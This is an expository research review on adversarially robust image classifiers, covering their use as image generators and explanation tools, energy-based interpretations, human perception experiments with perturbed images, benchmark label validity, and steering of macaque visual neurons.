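Perturbations computed on robust models turn photographs of one class into plausible images of another, yet most samples from these models' class regions look like noise. These findings are compatible mainly because the starting images differ. A photograph already has outlines, shading and a background, most of which can survive a perturbation that adds a beak and feathers, whereas a noise image has none of these. Just turning a CIFAR-10-sized noise image plain gray would require a perturbation of size about 16, more than three times the budget of 4.7 that Tsipras and colleagues used.

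A classifier's gradient also doesn't have to remove static that is equally common in both classes. It can add bird features to a photograph or to static. Only the most robust networks seem to remove enough static to leave a recognizable animal, and only for a few classes.

Almost all possible arrangements of pixels look like noise, so a decision region that contains even a small share of these noise images will consist almost entirely of them. A path from a photograph covers only a thin line through that region, so it can pass through natural-looking images even though they are rare there.

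The convincing images may not be inside the region that Salvatore and colleagues sampled. Robust networks typically give a correctly classified test image a probability of only 60% to 70%, well below the region's 90% threshold. When Salvatore and colleagues also searched from natural images toward the truck class, the distances were only slightly shorter than when they started from noise. For the most robust models, the region is therefore several times further away than a distance of 4.7. A perturbed photograph can look like a new class, and the network can rate that class as the most probable, long before its probability reaches 90%.

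A convincing path probably does not require a low-dimensional class region. Aggarwal and colleagues produced images of other classes even with a network that had only 4.53% robust accuracy at 8/255, the budget Salvatore and colleagues used to rank their models. The results from Salvatore and colleagues suggest that this network's class regions have close to 3,000 dimensions and consist almost entirely of noise.

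## Robust classifiers as image generators and explanation tools

If a robust model's gradient points toward the target class, following it should turn a nearly featureless image into a picture of a bird, as it does with a picture of a dog. Following it within the damaged part of a bird photograph should fill in what is missing. The changes should also show which features the model uses to recognize birds.

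### Making images without a generative network

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, tested this with one adversarially trained ResNet-50 per dataset. To make an image of class y, they

1. fit a normal distribution to the training images of that class, using their average and covariance;
2. draw a random image x₀, called the seed, from this distribution;
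3. use PGD to minimize the loss L(x, y) while keeping x within an ℓ2 distance ε of the seed.

The normal distribution captures the typical color of each pixel and how pairs of pixels vary together, so a seed consists of blurry patches of plausible color. For 224-by-224-pixel images, Santurkar and colleagues shrank the training images to a quarter of their width and height before fitting the distribution, then enlarged the seeds to full size. Any detail finer than a block of 4 by 4 pixels must therefore come from the classifier.

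Salvatore and colleagues started from pure noise, whereas a seed is already about as smooth as a photograph, so the gradient has no noise to remove.

Two common measures of image quality both use Inception, a standard classifier. The Inception Score is

exp( E[ Σᵧ p(y | x) log( p(y | x) / p(y) ) ] )

where p(y | x) is Inception's probability for class y on a generated image x, and p(y) is the average of that probability over all generated images. The score is high if Inception is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones. It summarizes Inception's representations of each set by an average μ and a covariance Σ, and computes

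‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training budget, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Budget for making images, ℓ2 | 30 | 40 |
| Inception Score, robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |
| Inception Score, BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 |
| Inception Score, real images | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| FID, robust classifier | not reported | 36.0 |
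| FID, BigGAN | not reported | 7.4 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier had a better Inception Score than BigGAN, the leading GAN of the time, but a much worse FID. Santurkar and colleagues explained that the classifier's images are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer to other networks and so probably make Inception overconfident. The FID is therefore the more credible measure. The classifier's images were still recognizable, even though it classified only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

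Generative models have improved since then. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* reports an FID of 3.37 on CIFAR-10. The method combines a flow model, which gradually transforms noise into an image, with a second network that corrects the flow model's errors.

### Editing photographs

Santurkar and colleagues used the same kind of gradient steps to edit images. To fill in a missing region, they minimized

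L(x′, y) + λ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₂

where m is 1 inside the missing region and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The second term penalizes changes to the intact part of the photograph. On Restricted ImageNet, they blanked out squares of 60 by 60 pixels, and many of the repaired images looked much like the originals. Some repairs differed from the original but were plausible, while others were clearly wrong.

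They also enlarged low-resolution photographs by a factor of eight. The results looked sharper than those of bicubic interpolation, a standard enlargement method, especially in the parts of the image that indicate its class. But they were only slightly closer to the true photographs. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from 21.30 to 21.53 decibels, or about 5% less squared error. The classifier can add a plausible eye but can't recover exactly what the original looked like.

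Rough sketches of animals became fairly realistic pictures when PGD raised the score of a chosen class. Increasing a single value in the network's representation, instead of a class score, added a feature such as grass or sky to a selected region.

Santurkar and colleagues tried to turn horses into zebras, apples into oranges and summer scenes into winter ones, training a separate classifier for each pair. This generally worked with an ℓ2 training budget. But a horse and zebra classifier trained with an ℓ∞ budget seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, so turning zebras into horses failed. The gradient points toward whatever the classifier has learned to associate with a class, which may not be the object people have in mind. This is a problem for image editing, but it helps explain the classifier because the edited picture shows the mistaken association.

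### Class scores as a density over images

An optimal classifier's gradient does not necessarily make an image more realistic, but it would if the class scores also measured how probable the image is. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed treating them that way. If f(x)[y] is the score for class y, they define

p(x, y) = exp( f(x)[y] ) / Z

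where Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Calculating Z would require an integral over all possible images, but it cancels out when comparing two images. Adding up the classes gives the probability of the image itself:

p(x) = Σᵧ exp( f(x)[y] ) / Z

Dividing the first formula by the second gives the usual softmax probabilities, so the classifier's answers stay the same. The energy of an image is the negative logarithm of its density, leaving out Z, so E(x, y) = −f(x)[y] and E(x) = −log Σᵧ exp( f(x)[y] ). Probable images have low energy.

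Any classifier defines such a density, but ordinary training does not make it meaningful. Adding 1 to every class score of an image leaves the class probabilities unchanged, yet makes the image 2.7 times as probable. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore trained their network to give real images a high p(x) as well as the correct label. At each training step, they generated images by starting from noise and repeatedly applying

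x ← x − (α/2) ∇ₓE(x) + random noise

where α is the step size. They then adjusted the weights to raise the energy of the generated images and lower that of real ones. The resulting model was 92.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary classifier, and its images had an FID of 38.4.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, argued that adversarial training does something similar. In terms of energy, the usual classification loss is

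L(x, y) = E(x, y) − E(x)

Energy-based training starts from noise, finds low-energy images and raises their energy, while adversarial training starts from a real image, finds a nearby high-energy one and lowers its energy. Both methods should leave real images in a flat region of low energy. Zhu and colleagues tracked E(x, y) over 50 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found that, as expected, the attacks raised it and the weight updates lowered it. The changes in E(x) fluctuated around zero.

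However, the objective of adversarial training, like that of ordinary training, does not determine the density. Adding the same number to all class scores of an image changes E(x, y) and E(x) equally, so the loss stays the same, with or without an attack. Zhu and colleagues call the low energy around real images a by-product. Adversarial training also never raises the energy of images far from the data, so some noise images could have lower energy than photographs.

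The energy-based reading predicts that following the raw class score will produce better images than following the softmax probability. Minimizing L lowers E(x, y) but also favors a higher E(x), which means a less probable image, and using the raw class score leaves out E(x). Zhu and colleagues saw this improvement in their examples of ships. They then changed the training to lower E(x, y) more directly, and the Inception Score on CIFAR-10 rose from 7.50 for the original robust classifiers to 8.80.

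Zhu and colleagues also trained classifiers on images with random noise instead of adversarial perturbations. With the strongest noise, the generated pictures contained recognizable cars, birds and ships, while with the weakest it was hard to make out any object. This agrees with what Kaur and colleagues found for randomized smoothing. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that random noise also raises the energy of an image, but less efficiently than an attack, so it has to be stronger.

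### One model for classification, robustness and generation

*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the energies of clean, attacked and generated images. In a standard model, attacks raised the energy by 10.18 on average, equivalent to making an image about 26,000 times less probable. The average increase was 5.93 for the model of Grathwohl and colleagues and 1.46 for an adversarially trained model. But generated images had energies closer to those of real images in energy-based models than in adversarially trained ones.

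Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a network to bring all three energies together. Its objective combines adversarial training, energy-based training and a new term,

min over θ of E[ max over x̃ of ( E(x̃ | x) − E(x) ) ]

where θ stands for the weights and x̃ is a perturbed version of the image x. The inner search finds the perturbation that raises the energy most, and the weight update reduces the difference. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

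| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grathwohl and colleagues | 92.90% | 4.28% | 38.40 |
| Best energy-based model for generation | 96.03% | 29.63% | 17.38 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 85.16% | 28.43% | 38.24 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 90.39% | 66.30% | 27.42 |

The new model is much more robust than the other three, but its images are worse than those of the best energy-based model and far worse than those of current generative models. Its robust accuracy is also below the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues achieved, although the new model was trained without synthetic images.

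Jiang and colleagues also trained a version of their model with parts of the objective removed. With adversarial training alone, the FID was 173.53. Adding the new term lowered it to 42.57, and then adding energy-based training lowered it only slightly more, to 39.67. Controlling the energy close to real images may therefore be enough to produce most of the improvement, which supports Zhu and colleagues' account. However, the comparison is less reliable because the run with adversarial training alone collapsed at epoch 41.

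FID also depends heavily on the starting images, so part of the generated images' quality comes from them. Jiang and colleagues report that WEAT, another robust classifier, had an FID of 30.74 with one way of choosing the starting images and 177.92 with another.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of model to ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*. They replaced the noisy sampling of Grathwohl and colleagues, which makes training unstable, with PGD. The network learns both to tell PGD's images from real ones and to classify under attack. In a later version, *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, they report that their model matches VAR-d16, which generates images step by step, and surpasses the diffusion models ADM-G and LDM-4-G. Papernotes' summary gives an FID of 3.29, less than half of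 BigGAN's 7.4 and about a tenth of the 36.0 that Santurkar and colleagues obtained.

This training closely resembles GAN training, with PGD in place of the generator. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, it compares PGD's images with real ones. Adding that comparison has brought a classifier close to good generative models, so it is probably an important part of what the earlier robust classifiers lacked.

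### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest meaningful change to an input that would alter a model's answer. For a photograph classified as a cat, it could be a similar picture with a longer muzzle and drooping ears that the model classifies as a dog. Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 to find such an input by minimizing

r(x*, x) + λ · ℓ( f(x), y′ )

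where x* is the original input, r is a distance, y′ is the desired class and ℓ is the classification loss. A targeted attack solves almost the same problem, except that it usually sets a fixed budget for the distance instead of adding a penalty. With an ordinary distance between pixels and a standard model, the solution is likely to be the cat with some invisible noise.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the debate over whether counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues suggested that the distances used in attacks favor many tiny changes over a few meaningful ones, and that adversarial examples do not belong to any possible world, meaning that they lie off the data manifold. Browne and Swift replied in 2020 that neither difference settles the matter, and that the distinction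 depends on whether the change involves features people understand. Zaher and colleagues agree that the manifold does not separate explanations from attacks, since attacks can also succeed on it, but they argue that a suitable distance can.

Invisible noise accurately describes how a standard model's answer can be changed, but it is useless for learning which visible features matter. This is less of a problem with a robust classifier, because the perturbations that change its answer are more often visible and meaningful.

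Augustin, Meinke and Hein used robust classifiers for explanations in this way in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), as did Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022). Zaher and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that robust models give meaningful counterfactuals. However, such explanations apply only to the robust models themselves, and most classifiers in use are not robust.

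### Shortest paths measured with robust features

Zaher and colleagues wanted to explain standard classifiers, so they used a robust network only to measure distance. Their method, called perceptual counterfactual geodesics, also needs a generator g, which turns a latent code z into an image, and an encoder that finds the code for a given photograph. A geodesic is a shortest path under a given distance. The method represents a path by codes z₀, z₁, …, z_T and looks for the one that minimizes

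½ Σᵢ Σₖ (wₖ/δt) ‖ hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ)) ‖²

where hₖ is the output of layer k in a robust ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 training budget of 3, wₖ keeps large layers from dominating, and δt = 1/T. Squaring the differences penalizes sudden jumps. Ten equal steps of size 1 add up to 10, for example, whereas a single jump of size 10 costs 100.

The search has two phases.

1. Encode the original photograph and a photograph of the target class, such as a cat and an arbitrary dog. Keep both ends fixed and adjust the codes between them for 200 steps.
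2. Release the dog end and spend 300 steps minimizing the path's cost plus a penalty for not being classified as a dog. At regular intervals, cut the path at the point closest to the cat that the classifier still calls a dog, then fill in new intermediate codes.

The second phase pulls the dog toward the cat, so the final image keeps much of the original's pose, lighting and background. The choice of dog has little effect on the result. Zaher and colleagues repeated the search 15 times per cat with different dogs, and the results differed from one another only 21% as much as randomly chosen dogs do, as measured by LPIPS.

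To test the distance itself, they connected the same pairs of images under four different distances and described the results by eye.

| Distance used for the path | Images along the way |
|---|---|
| Straight line between latent codes | Ambiguous classes, warped shapes and deformed textures |
| Differences between pixel values | Incoherent blends of features from both images |
| Features of a standard ResNet-50 | More coherent, but with fading, shifts in lighting and sudden changes of class |
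| Features of a robust ResNet-50 | Smooth and consistent |

The generator was the same in all four cases, so the differences come from the distance used. Engstrom and colleagues had also found that standard features work worse than robust ones for interpolation. The same holds here, even though the generator limits the search to images it can produce.

Zaher and colleagues also measured the average LPIPS step along paths from original animal photographs to their counterfactuals. It was 0.07 for their method, 0.51 for a straight line between latent codes and 0.48 for a curved line on a sphere. The two larger figures are surprising because the originals and counterfactuals were only 0.24 apart on average in their main comparison on the same dataset, so images along the simple paths would have to differ greatly from both the original and the counterfactual. They did not report this measure for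 paths based on pixels or standard features, so the comparison that isolates the effect of robust features relies on visual judgment.

### How much of the realism comes from the generator

All the final images in this method come from StyleGAN, a GAN trained to produce realistic faces, animals or leaves. Sharp fur and believable lighting are therefore largely due to the generator, and Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot fix a badly trained one. But a good generator does not ensure a convincing counterfactual. Another method used the same generator but only followed the classifier's gradient through the latent space, and it often produced distorted or ambiguous animals.

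The table compares the two methods on animal photographs. Robust FID replaces Inception with a robust network, and LPIPS measures how far the counterfactual is from the original.

| Method | Classifier to explain | FID | Robust FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the gradient in latent space | Standard | 25.4 | 39.7 | 0.89 |
| Following the gradient in latent space | Robust | 13.2 | 16.6 | 0.41 |
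| Perceptual counterfactual geodesics | Standard | 8.5 | 9.4 | 0.23 |

With the generator and the method unchanged, switching to a robust classifier cut the FID roughly in half. This is good evidence that robust gradients contribute something that the generator does not. The further improvement in the last row is harder to attribute because that method starts from both the original image and a real photograph of the target class, while the other method starts only from the original.

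Making the explanation realistic may also make it less faithful to a standard classifier, because the robust distance and the generator both discourage the faint patterns that such a classifier often relies on. The final image changes the classifier's answer in 95% of cases, so the visible features are usually enough to change it. But the explanation doesn't show that a much smaller, invisible change would usually have worked too. The images of Santurkar and colleagues are less realistic, but they are more direct evidence about the classifier because they were made without a generative network.

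### Guiding generative models

A classifier can also steer a diffusion model while it turns noise into an image. At each step, the method adds the classifier's gradient to the diffusion model's own direction:

∇ₓ log p(x) + s · ∇ₓ log p(y | x)

The first term makes the image more realistic, the second makes it more typical of class y, and s sets the strength of the guidance. The diffusion model moves the image toward probable images, which a classifier's gradient alone may not do.

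Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, adversarially trained a classifier to guide a diffusion model, adapting the classifier to the noise levels that occur during generation. It gave better images than a standard classifier when both were used with the same random seeds and class labels. Since the diffusion process was otherwise the same, the improvement must come from the classifier's gradients.

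A robust classifier's gradients can also correct a generative model's errors. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* trains a classifier to distinguish the intermediate images a flow model produces when generating from noise from those it produces when run backward from real photographs. The classifier's gradient then moves generated images toward the second group. On CIFAR-10, one correction lowered the FID from 4.34 to 3.57, and five lowered it to 3.47. A network trained to estimate the direction toward more probable images reached a slightly better 3.45 with a single correction. Without adversarial training, the classifier's gradients were unstable, and additional corrections did not reliably improve the images.

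## What people see in the perturbed images

Tsipras and colleagues wrote that people could often mistake their perturbed images for another class, but this was their own judgment from looking at the images. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested the claim on 119 people recruited online.

### Nine possible answers

The photographs came from Restricted ImageNet, and people chose among its nine animal classes. Each trial had three steps.

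1. The person pressed a button in the middle of the screen, which drew their gaze there.
2. An image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank gray screen for another 200.
3. Nine labeled buttons appeared around the center, in a new random order each time. The person picked the best description, with no time limit.

Gaziv and colleagues made the perturbations by running PGD on four ResNet-50 networks, which they called guide models. One was a standard model, and the other three were adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Untargeted perturbations pushed each photograph away from its own class, and targeted ones pushed it toward each of the other eight classes.

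*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* concentrates on perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 30, because random noise of that size hardly affects people. According to its supplement, people misclassified 11.6% of unaltered images and 13.4% of images with random noise of size 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so the largest of these perturbations is less than a quarter of that distance.

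Some people answer at random now and then because their attention slips. To correct for this, each session included pictures of a plain blue circle or triangle, which an attentive person would always get right. If a person answers at random in a share γ of trials and chooses a class with a measured frequency p̂, the corrected frequency is

p = (p̂ − γ/9) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 5%, about the average, a measured 58% becomes 60%. The correction therefore matters little.

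Untargeted perturbations of size 30, made with the guide trained at a budget of 3, changed about 90% of people's answers to something other than the original class. Perturbations from the standard guide had almost no effect at any size up to 30. Random noise of the same size also does little, so the effect must come from the content of the robust perturbations rather than their size.

People picked the target class about 60% of the time when images had targeted perturbations of size 30. Guessing randomly among the nine classes would give 11%, but that baseline is too high because people rarely mistake an ordinary photograph of a dog for a crab. People mislabeled 11.6% of unaltered images, and if those errors were spread evenly over the eight wrong classes, each would get about 1.5% of the answers.

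Gaziv and colleagues also blended each photograph with a random photograph of the target class, stopping at the same distance from the original. People answered at the same rates as they did for unaltered images. If two photographs are 130 apart, a step of 30 gives a mixture of 77% original and 23% target, so the second animal is only faintly visible. A perturbation guided by a robust classifier can use the whole step to change the features that distinguish the two animals.

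### People change their answers later than models

To compare people with models fairly, Gaziv and colleagues showed the same images to a second network of each kind, trained from different random starting weights. The perturbations were computed from the guide network's gradients, so they were tailored to the guide but not to people or the second network. They had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as the second robust network's.

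The blended images of Tsipras and colleagues did not show whether the model's answer and a person's judgment change at the same point. If the factor of two also holds along a single path, the robust model will usually switch to "bird" about halfway to the point where people do. Between those two points, the model is wrong by human standards, even though both call the final image a bird. However, the factor comes from averages over separately made perturbations, and this study did not track individual paths.

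The strength of the robust training also mattered. People began to choose the target class more than 10% of the time at a perturbation size of about 9 with the guide trained at a budget of 3, and about 11 with the guide trained at a budget of 10. The guide trained at a budget of 1 did worse on this measure than blending in a photograph. Tsipras and colleagues used a training budget of 1 for their ℓ2 pictures on Restricted ImageNet, so some of those pictures might not have convinced independent raters. However, they allowed a larger perturbation, of 40, and trained on fewer classes.

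An intermediate optimum is consistent with the peak Srinivas and colleagues found when they scored gradients numerically. It also qualifies what Aggarwal and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10, where a very small training budget was enough to make features of another class appear. A researcher looking for such features can see them even when they are too weak to change most people's answers.

### Other starting images and other targets

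Gaziv and colleagues repeated the targeted experiment with different starting images, using the guide trained at a budget of 3 and perturbations of size 30.

| Starting image | People chose the target class |
|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet photographs | 60% |
| Photographs of the same nine classes from outside that dataset | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
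| Random noise | 70% |

The effect barely depends on the dataset, so it does not come from a peculiarity of ImageNet photographs. The figure for noise is harder to interpret because, although perturbing noise had the highest success rate, Gaziv and colleagues report that it often failed to give convincing images for some target classes.

These images can't look like photographs because the perturbation is too small to remove most of the noise. If every pixel value is random between 0 and 1, the image is at an ℓ2 distance of about 112 from plain gray. A perturbation of norm 30 could remove at most 27% of the noise's contrast, and only if none of it went toward drawing an animal. But people can see a large shape through fine noise. By the ratio used earlier for randomized smoothing, a pattern with an ℓ2 norm of 30 stands out from this noise by a factor of about 100 if an observer can combine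 all its pixels.

Noise also contains no other animal to compete with the one the perturbation adds. A photograph of a dog that has gained a beak still looks much like a dog, but in noise a vague beak is the only clue. Someone who has to pick one of nine animals will probably pick "bird", even if the image would never pass for a picture of one.

Gaziv and colleagues also used the guide to perturb images toward animals outside the original nine classes, such as a koala, an octopus or a zebra. For each new class, they averaged the guide's representations of 60 photographs, then used PGD to bring the starting image's representation close to that average. People still tended to choose the intended animal, though less often than with the original nine classes.

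Another test targeted a pair of classes, such as frog and bird. Complete success would mean that people chose each class half the time. The results fell short of this, but the guide often produced images in which people recognized both. Gaziv and colleagues noticed that it combined the two classes rather than simply putting a frog in one corner and a bird in another, because the limited budget favored changes that served both at once. Combinations of three classes were mostly too difficult at this size.

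### Perturbations seen for a moment

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) had already influenced people's answers with images made without robust models. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another one, and perhaps a person. They also gave the networks an extra first layer that imitates the eye by blurring the image away from its center.

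Each of 38 people saw an image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random high-contrast patterns that interrupted their processing of it. They then chose between two classes: dog or cat, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The perturbations had an ℓ∞ size of 32/255, which allows a root-mean-square change of up to 0.125 per value, compared with 0.08 in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments.

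Any perturbation might cause errors by making the image less clear, so Elsayed and colleagues also added each perturbation upside down. Flipping a perturbation preserves its overall statistics but breaks its alignment with the image. People made more errors with the upright perturbations for all three pairs, although the difference was only borderline significant for spiders and snakes.

A second control left the correct answer out of the choices. For example, people might see an airplane perturbed toward "dog" and choose between "dog" and "cat". Both answers are wrong, so making the image less clear could not favor either one, yet people chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs.

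The effect was small. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and estimate that the upright perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped ones. With unlimited time, people confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of perturbed images and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that perturbations this large may simply cover up important details.

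They then used smaller perturbations, with ℓ∞ sizes from 2/255 to 16/255, and gave people as much time as they wanted. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. For example, one might be perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", and people chose which looked more like a cat. They agreed with the networks about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same rate would result if the perturbation determined 12% of the choices and people guessed the rest.

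These results are compatible with the near-zero effect of the standard guide in the nine-way test. Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to compare two nearly identical images, so a faint difference could decide the answer. In the nine-way test, it would have to outweigh a clearly visible animal. Elsayed and colleagues also attacked several networks together, and Menn and colleagues later showed that the features shared by many networks' perturbations are easier to recognize.

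The two kinds of perturbation differ more clearly in how their effects depend on viewing time. Elsayed and colleagues chose perturbations small enough that a person with unlimited time would generally still see the original class, so they could say that hurried participants had been fooled. Gaziv and colleagues found that the disruption they measured stayed largely the same when people saw the images for up to 800 milliseconds.

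Gaziv and colleagues interpret their result as a weakness of human vision, and describe the perturbations as "wormholes" that lead from one percept to a very different one nearby. But if people still call the image a bird after a longer look, it arguably shows a bird now, and nobody has been fooled. On that interpretation, the result is surprising because such a small change in pixels can make an image show something else. Human labels can't settle which interpretation is right, because they are also the usual way to determine an image's true class. Elsayed and colleagues foresaw this problem for any attempt to fool people who have unlimited time.

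### What a choice from a list can establish

An earlier dispute showed how much the results can depend on the answers people are given to choose from. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) concluded that people can anticipate how a machine will label many kinds of adversarial image, including ones that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that the agreement between people and machines was weak and varied greatly from person to person and image to image. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as color. Agreement fell to nearly chance when the study controlled for the choice of images and the answers on offer.

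The same objection applies to a list of nine animals. A greenish texture may be enough to make "frog" the best available answer, and people could not reply that they saw a dog with strange colors or no animal at all. Many of the noise images were unconvincing, yet their success rate was 70%, which suggests that the objection matters in practice.

The objection that people are only guessing from color and texture is weaker for photographs. The original animal's name is also on the list, so the new features have to outweigh those of an animal that was easy to recognize before the perturbation. People also answered the same question for every guide, and only the robust guides had much influence on their answers. Even if people were guessing from color and texture, the robust guides must have supplied color and texture that people associate with the right animal.

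The test does not measure realism. Everyone could label a dog's body with insect wings "insect" even though it looks like no real animal. Asking people to name the object in their own words, or to tell perturbed images from real photographs, would test realism more directly.

An average of 60% also doesn't measure how much people agree with one another. The average would be the same if every image convinced 60% of people or if 60% of the images convinced everyone and the rest convinced no one. If two people judged each image, both would choose the target for 36% of the images in the first case and 60% in the second. Gaziv and colleagues required at least two raters per image but did not report how often raters of the same image agreed, and they list which changes work for all people as an open question.

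The answers for two-class targets are similarly ambiguous. If half are "frog" and half are "bird", each person may have seen a hybrid and picked one of its parts, or some people may have seen only a frog and others only a bird. Reznik and colleagues point out that success with images a model has made doesn't show that people and the model draw the boundary between two classes in the same place.

### Benchmark attacks that change the label

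If the perturbations that fool a robust model also change what people see, some of the model's recorded errors may not be mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues examined this for their record-setting CIFAR-10 model. AutoAttack had caused it to misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labeled all 2,629 attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labeled the unaltered versions.

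On average, people were 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, as the model had. Under that assumption, average human accuracy on the whole test set is 90.46%. The figure for GPT-4 was 85.31%.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images recorded as model failures, 727 (about 28%) were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the model, so the attack had apparently produced a picture of another class. Most of the rest were ambiguous.

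Perturbations within the benchmark's budget have an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.74. Paiton and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 boat that could pass for a car after a change of only 1.12, so the budget is plausibly large enough to make some images look like another class.

The table shows how removing the invalid images affects the results.

| | All images | Valid images only |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of the model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
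| Estimated human accuracy | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

The benchmark therefore makes the model look further from perfect than it is by human standards. A model that agreed with people on every image would score about 90%, close to the limit the team had extrapolated for robust accuracy. But the model is still about 17 points behind people whether or not the invalid images are counted, and most of its errors are on images that people can still label correctly.

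The human ceiling is a rough estimate. The raters were three researchers who worked on the project, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that people misread some of them even without an attack. Average human accuracy works out to about 64% on the 2,629 attacked images and between 85% and 89% on the originals, based on the reported figures. If so, at least 3 of the 9.5 percentage points between the ceiling and a perfect score would have been lost even without an attack.

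The ceiling also applies only to images made to defeat this model. People might do much worse on images made by following the gradients of human vision, if that were possible. Attacks on a standard model, which don't have to change the visible object, should produce fewer invalid images.

Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing images from the benchmark if people no longer recognize them, and designing attacks that preserve the true class. Their preliminary results indicate that the attacks used during training can also produce invalid images. Tsipras and colleagues had expected this problem at much larger perturbation budgets.

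### Steering neurons in monkeys

Brain responses offer evidence that doesn't depend on choosing from a list of answers. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a robust model to control activity in the macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the highest stage of the brain's main pathway for recognizing objects.

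1. On the first day, they recorded the responses of about ten sites to at least 10,000 photographs. Each site was an electrode that picked up several neurons.
2. Overnight, they fitted a model that predicted these responses from the features of a robust ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 training budget of 2. PGD then changed new photographs so that the predicted activity of chosen sites would rise while the others stayed nearly the same.
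3. On the second day, they showed the monkeys the original and perturbed photographs and compared the responses.

One site fired between 54 and 294 times per second for unaltered photographs and an average of 514 times per second for perturbed ones. In tests that targeted combinations of sites, the intended change was typically 2.7 standard deviations of the normal response, about 2.6 times as large as the side effects on other activity. Four standard deviations cover nearly the whole normal range. The model ranked the possible targets fairly well by how easy they were to reach, but it generally overestimated the size of the changes.

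The researchers could barely see these perturbations, but they did not test what the monkeys or other people perceived. A strong change in IT activity may therefore leave the apparent object unchanged, so controlling neural activity is not a substitute for asking people what they see. The study also had no standard model for comparison, so it can't show whether robust training was necessary.

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a standard and a robust ResNet-50 by fitting both to the same IT sites, in regions that respond to faces. The two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each model to change ten photographs in 11 steps, with target responses ranging from well below to well above a site's usual response. The table gives the average correlation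 between the intended and measured activity over five sites per monkey.

| | Robust model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 | 0.308 |

The robust model's images seemed to emphasize coherent face contours, while the standard model's images emphasized textures such as hair and fur. Prince and colleagues also made images for which one model predicted strong neural activity and the other predicted weak activity. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' actual activity.

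A wider version of the study (Wang, 2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*) covered five macaques, three visual areas and ten networks. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet and the vision transformer controlled the neurons most consistently, so the advantage of adversarial training does not depend on one architecture.

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how two models can predict neurons' responses equally well yet differ so much in how well they control them. In its simplified account, a model predicts a neuron's response as w·x, where x lists the features of an image and w their fitted weights. To raise the response, the model moves x along w. Natural images vary little in some features, especially fine detail, so a large error in the weight of such a feature hardly affects predictions.

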